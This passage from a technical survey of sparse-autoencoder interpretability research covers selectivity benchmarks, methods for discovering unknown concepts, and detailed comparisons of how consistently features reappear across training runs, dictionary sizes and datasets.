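A test has to measure what else changes in order to detect mixtures. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes several tests of this kind. RAVEL examines whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the atoms for one concept impairs the detection of that concept alone. The collection also covers unlearning, feature absorption, and the removal of unwanted cues from a classifier. In *SAEBench*, autoencoders with better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably do better on practical tasks.

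Selectivity tests come closer to the formal criterion Me = PSz because they penalise concepts that are mixed together. But they cover only attributes that someone has chosen and labelled. If "Golden Gate Bridge" is mixed with fog and the test measures only cities and countries, the test will miss the mixture.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results in detection, steering and unlearning to researchers specifying the concept in advance. They see finding unknown concepts as the strength of sparse autoencoders. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as relevant beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not have suspected that it affects how often people click on a headline.

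One of their examples is a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) for generating hypotheses from texts:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings.
2. Select the atoms that best predict an outcome, such as clicks.
3. Have a language model name these atoms.
4. Label texts for the named concepts and test whether they really predict the outcome.

Movva and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder with topic models, word sequences, coordinates selected directly from the embedding, and hypotheses from a prompted language model. The sparse autoencoder produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A linear probe could not be used in this test because training one requires labels for a concept, and the concepts had not yet been identified.

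The fourth step makes the method tolerant of bad atoms. If an atom mixes "surprise" with "questions" and the language model names it "surprise", the final test uses new labels for surprise, so it no longer depends on the atom's direction. An unreliable atom leads to a failed hypothesis, whereas in detection or steering it directly produces wrong results. A successful hypothesis is about headlines and clicks, and does not imply that the atom matched a component or that any network uses the concept.

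Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had written a line ending in "grab it" and was about to write a rhyming second line. A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and they intervened on the model's activations to confirm this. The conclusion depends on the feature being specific to rabbits, because activity in a feature that responded to all animals would be weak evidence of which word the model had planned.

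Peng and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. Some researchers accept the distinction but consider known concepts more important, since making a model safer often means controlling a behaviour people can already name. Others think the distinction gives up too readily on using sparse autoencoders for known concepts. Peng and colleagues themselves cite successes with known concepts, such as removing concepts from image generators, and do not rule out that sparse autoencoders will become competitive on such tasks. The results of Jørgensen and Hansen strengthen the second objection, although prompting still steers models better.

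Testing each concept in the dictionary with new labels removes false discoveries, but it cannot reveal concepts missing from the dictionary. In an audit of a hiring model, for instance, the list of atoms might include job titles and universities but nothing about age. The model might not use age, or it might encode age, which the autoencoder then merged with "years of experience". To distinguish these cases, an auditor would have to think of age and test for it directly, for example by changing only the age in otherwise identical applications.

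## Whether repeated runs find the same directions

Tests against human labels cover only concepts that someone has thought of. Researchers can instead run a discovery method twice and compare the results, which needs no labels and covers every direction the method returns. They change one thing between runs, usually the random seed, the dictionary size or the training data, and count how many directions reappear. Nearly all of this research concerns sparse autoencoders, because their training starts from random values and can produce different directions each time.

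### Measuring agreement

The atoms of a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers first match them one-to-one between runs with the Hungarian algorithm. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the encoder's reading vectors and the decoder's atoms separately. They call a feature shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both. Other researchers report the average cosine similarity of the matched atoms, which is the decoder cosine similarity (DCS) from the synthetic experiments.

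The two measures can give quite different results for the same pair of runs. If 60% of the atoms have a counterpart with a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have one with a similarity of 0.5, the average similarity is 0.77, but only 60% of the atoms are shared. If every atom had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 and no atoms would be shared.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above what random directions would reach, but it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. An atom halfway between perpendicular directions for "dog" and "labrador" has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

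The runs must also start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the GemmaScope collection started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably explains why another group found well-matched features across neighbouring layers.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, shared 30%.

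One feature without a match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description predicted its activity well, so the unmatched features were not all noise. Its assigned counterpart in the second run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in a run still had no match in any of the other eight. The curve they fitted to these results levels off above zero, so more runs would probably not produce a match for every feature.

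Song and colleagues were more optimistic in a 2025 position paper, where they urged researchers to report consistency routinely. When they trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.80.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth feedforward layer | Running sum of layer outputs at layer 8 |
| Number of atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
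| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Measure | Share of features above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder | Average similarity in the decoder |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

The difference is partly due to the measure. In Song and colleagues' experiment, about 17% of the matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58, which the average doesn't show. A language model compared descriptions of the matched atoms and rated these pairs between 1.7 and 4.1 out of 10 for similarity of meaning, compared with 8.3 for the closer pairs.

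Dictionary size probably matters too. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when they added atoms or let more of them be active at once. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases agreement, but Song and colleagues trained on less text, so training time cannot explain their higher agreement.

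How often a feature is active also affects its stability. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity was 0.51 for features active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million and 0.96 for the most common ones. We would expect this if dictionaries recover common concepts first. A single run is therefore least reliable for rare concepts, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

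The two groups disagree about which design is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK autoencoders. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where their L1 autoencoders had many rare, unstable features. Different settings could explain the disagreement, since the strength of the L1 penalty determines how many features are rare. Results from an image network, described next, support Paulo and Belrose's finding.

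### Keeping atoms close to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to stabilise the dictionary by tying its atoms to real embeddings. As in archetypal analysis, each atom must be a weighted average of embeddings, so it lies in the convex hull of the data. Because there are far too many embeddings to give each one a weight, they first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres using k-means. The relaxed version also lets each atom deviate slightly from the hull:

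V = WC + Λ,

where the rows of C are the cluster centres, W contains the weights and Λ the small deviations. Training adjusts W and Λ while C stays fixed.

They trained each method four times on DINOv2, an image network, with 2,000 atoms.

| Method | Average similarity between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
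| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The archetypal autoencoder was about as stable as convex NMF, an older factorisation method, and reconstructed the embeddings about as well as TopK. This is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the convex hull.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues standardised the embeddings, which normally sets their mean to zero. The zero vector is then a weighted average of the cluster centres, with a positive weight on each, so a small enough step from zero in any direction the centres span stays inside their convex hull. The constraint therefore limits an atom's length but excludes almost no direction, and the autoencoder can offset a short atom with a larger score.

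The starting point may matter more. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the initial atoms are the first cluster centres in the list. Runs that use the same centres would begin with identical dictionaries whatever their seed. Researchers could separate the two effects by starting ordinary TopK autoencoders from the same centres.

The average similarity is also harder to interpret for this dictionary. We can calculate from the stable rank that a single direction accounts for 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal atoms, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel, Lubana and colleagues see this as a sign of a well-structured dictionary, but it also raises the similarity between atoms that stand for different things.

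Their best evidence comes from a test with known objects rather than from repeated runs. They made collages of four objects from a known set, passed them through an image network, and trained autoencoders with one atom per object in the set. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single atom indicated whether that object was in the picture. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 0.81 for TopK. In a set of 20 objects, an atom that was never active would be right 80% of the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks. However, this test does not show what happens when some objects usually appear together.

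### Changing the autoencoder or replacing its encoder

Nelson and colleagues tested their modified autoencoder, iSAE, on Pythia-160M and DINOv2, using 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time. They compared the dictionaries from two runs by DCS and the codes by the overlap of their active atoms (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one).

| Autoencoder | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: overlap | DINOv2: dictionary | DINOv2: overlap |
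|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| TopK with negative scores | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active atoms for a typical input. An analyst who explained one prediction with both autoencoders would get two lists of 40 concepts that differ in about 17, although the dictionaries are fairly similar.

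On Pythia-160M, all of the improvement came from allowing negative scores, and adding iSAE's penalty on similar atoms undid part of it. The penalty did help the codes on DINOv2. iSAE-ME, which computes the scores in five rounds, reconstructed the activations best in both networks but was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues therefore suspect that the obstacle to stability is optimisation, not a limit on what the encoder can represent.

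Choi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with ConSDL, their method that replaces the encoder with a separate search for each code. They tested 36 settings with three seeds each, covering two image networks and two small language models, dictionaries with 4, 8 or 16 times as many atoms as coordinates, and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for the dictionary (DCS) and 0.78 for the codes (MCC, the average correlation between matched scores). These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six other autoencoders, including iSAE.

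That average includes some weak competitors. Compared with the best competitor on each measure, ConSDL gained only 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for codes. Its main advantage is doing well on both. The method with the closest dictionary score had much less consistent codes.

The researchers also removed parts of ConSDL to see what each contributed. On the image network CLIP, with 12,288 atoms, the version without the similarity penalty had a DCS of 0.85 but contained 5,564 near-duplicate atoms. The full method had a DCS of 0.78 and one duplicate. Choosing the method with the highest DCS would therefore have meant choosing a dictionary in which almost half the atoms were redundant. Duplicates make matching easier because several atoms can match the same direction. The ReLU autoencoders in this study also had many duplicates, which might help explain why some researchers find the L1 design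 more stable.

ConSDL's agreement on real networks is well below its near-perfect recovery on synthetic data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, concepts with more unequal frequencies, or concepts not stored as single directions. They did not test models with billions of parameters, such as the one on which Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement.

### Different dictionary sizes

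Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from their recovery principle, the theorem that a growing dictionary recovers concepts in order of frequency. Features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different data should share the concepts that are common in both datasets, and large dictionaries should contain both general and specific concepts. They tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, training autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 90 million texts.

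For each of the 4,096 atoms in a medium-sized dictionary, Peng and colleagues looked for a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. In the two models, 73% and 69% of the atoms had a match in all five. When they compared the atoms' activity on texts instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

This result and the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found come from different tests, so they do not necessarily conflict. A dictionary with 4,096 atoms contains mostly common concepts, which are the most stable, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates for each match. Peng and colleagues also compared only the decoder's atoms. Their theory implies that the shared proportion should fall as dictionaries grow, because the added atoms represent ever rarer concepts.

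The matches also include some mixtures. Peng and colleagues treated the atoms of their largest dictionary as the true ones and wrote each atom of the smaller dictionaries as a combination of these. In a dictionary with 2,048 atoms, the atom for words starting with "ab" was 0.85 times the true "ab" atom plus 0.36 times the atom for all words starting with "a". The two true atoms are nearly perpendicular, so the mixture has a similarity of about 0.85 with "ab" and easily counts as a match. An explanation based on it would still attribute part of the effect of "a" to "ab".

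Words starting with "a" are also an example of a general concept that vanishes and returns. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the best atom for "a" was active.

| Atoms in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate atoms now represented most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary again had an atom for the general concept, along with atoms for the specific ones. The two largest dictionaries were best at detecting concepts at every level of three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species.

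However, Peng and colleagues capped the number of active atoms at 32 in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the general concept no longer vanished. They conclude that too strict a limit may be the main cause of splitting, so the example is weak evidence that a larger dictionary alone would bring back a lost concept.

### Different data and different amounts of data

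Peng and colleagues tested the second prediction by training dictionaries with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms in one dictionary had a match in another. For PCA, the median share with a match was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

PCA is a weak baseline here because most of the thousands of directions in a PCA of text embeddings have small and similar variances, which makes them unstable. The collections also overlap: one contained all the texts in the other four, and only two of the ten pairs were designed to share no data. Still, chance similarity would produce almost no matches, so dictionaries trained on different texts do find many of the same directions.

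Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) provide some counter-evidence in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. The results below are for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: shared with the reference | ReLU: shared with the reference |
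|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Autoencoders trained on 25 to 50 million tokens already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference and scored close to it on several practical tests, but more than half of their features were different. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that similar performance is not evidence of similar features, and that researchers who interpret single features should check whether those features reappear.

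A weaker kind of agreement appeared much earlier. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK features, although the matched atoms had an average similarity of only 0.45. Training may have begun to move the atoms towards the same concepts, or the agreement may be left over from the starting values. In two of the three examples of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues give, the feature has the same position number in both dictionaries. With thousands of atoms, this would be extremely unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random values. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

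It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. If they used each activation once, the smallest run had about 2,400 steps and the reference run about 244,000, so the smallest run may have stopped too early.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features, those that differ between runs, lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear from run to run. The autoencoders would then find the same plane, for example, but different axes within it, which resembles partial identifiability. They also found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, which would explain why performance stabilizes before the features do.

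### What disagreement shows

Nelson and colleagues call consistency a prerequisite for finding the true concepts. They argue that if two autoencoders yield different mechanisms for the same network, the mechanisms cannot both be correct. This holds if each dictionary is meant to list every concept. But two incomplete dictionaries can differ because each contains true concepts that the other lacks, as with the Supreme Court citations.

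When dictionaries have too many atoms, they can also differ between runs even if each recovers the true concepts well. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, 80 true concepts generated the data and the autoencoders had 160 atoms. The average similarity between each true concept and its best-matching atom was 0.95, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The average between runs includes the 80 surplus atoms, which match no true concept and can differ in every run.

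Low average agreement between runs is therefore a reason to distrust a dictionary as a whole, but some of its atoms may still be correct. Analysts can't identify these from a single run, so they should report each atom's consistency across runs as well as the average.

### What agreement shows

In Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, consistency correlated strongly with recovery. Each data point is one method in one setting, and the settings range from easy to very hard. A method that fails in a hard setting usually fails differently each time, so both consistency and recovery are low. The correlation shows that consistency can be used to detect failures caused by unstable training, but Choi and colleagues state that consistency does not establish recovery.

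A method can also return the same wrong directions in every run. In the earlier example, two concepts with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 are stored on perpendicular axes, and PCA returns their sum and difference. Between two independent samples of 10,000 embeddings, the PCA directions would typically differ by about 0.3 degrees, so the average similarity between runs is 1.00 to two decimal places. But each direction is 45 degrees away from both concepts, which gives a recovery of only 0.71.

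Song and colleagues describe consistency as a practical lower bound on recovery because it was no higher than recovery in their experiments. However, the PCA example shows that consistency can be higher than recovery.

Changing the data does not always reveal the error either. If a second collection has a weaker correlation, PCA returns the same sum and difference. If the variance of the first concept rises to 4 instead, the directions turn by 22 degrees. They are still wrong, and their similarity to the old ones is 0.93, so they would count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

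Consistent mistakes may also occur in sparse dictionaries. On CLIP, about 9,000 ConSDL atoms reappeared across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder. Choi and colleagues report that the extra atoms represent finer concepts. For example, a small ConSDL dictionary had one atom for golden retrievers, and a larger one had six related atoms for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies.

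The angles between these atoms are also consistent with feature absorption, which an L1 penalty like ConSDL's encourages. The six atoms have similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original atom and about 0.5 with each other. If each one were an equal mixture of a general retriever direction and a perpendicular direction of its own, its similarity would be 0.71 with the general direction and 0.5 with each of the other atoms. The atoms might instead represent real concepts whose encoding directions happen to be similar. More seeds would not settle the question, because the penalty would favour the same mixtures in every run.
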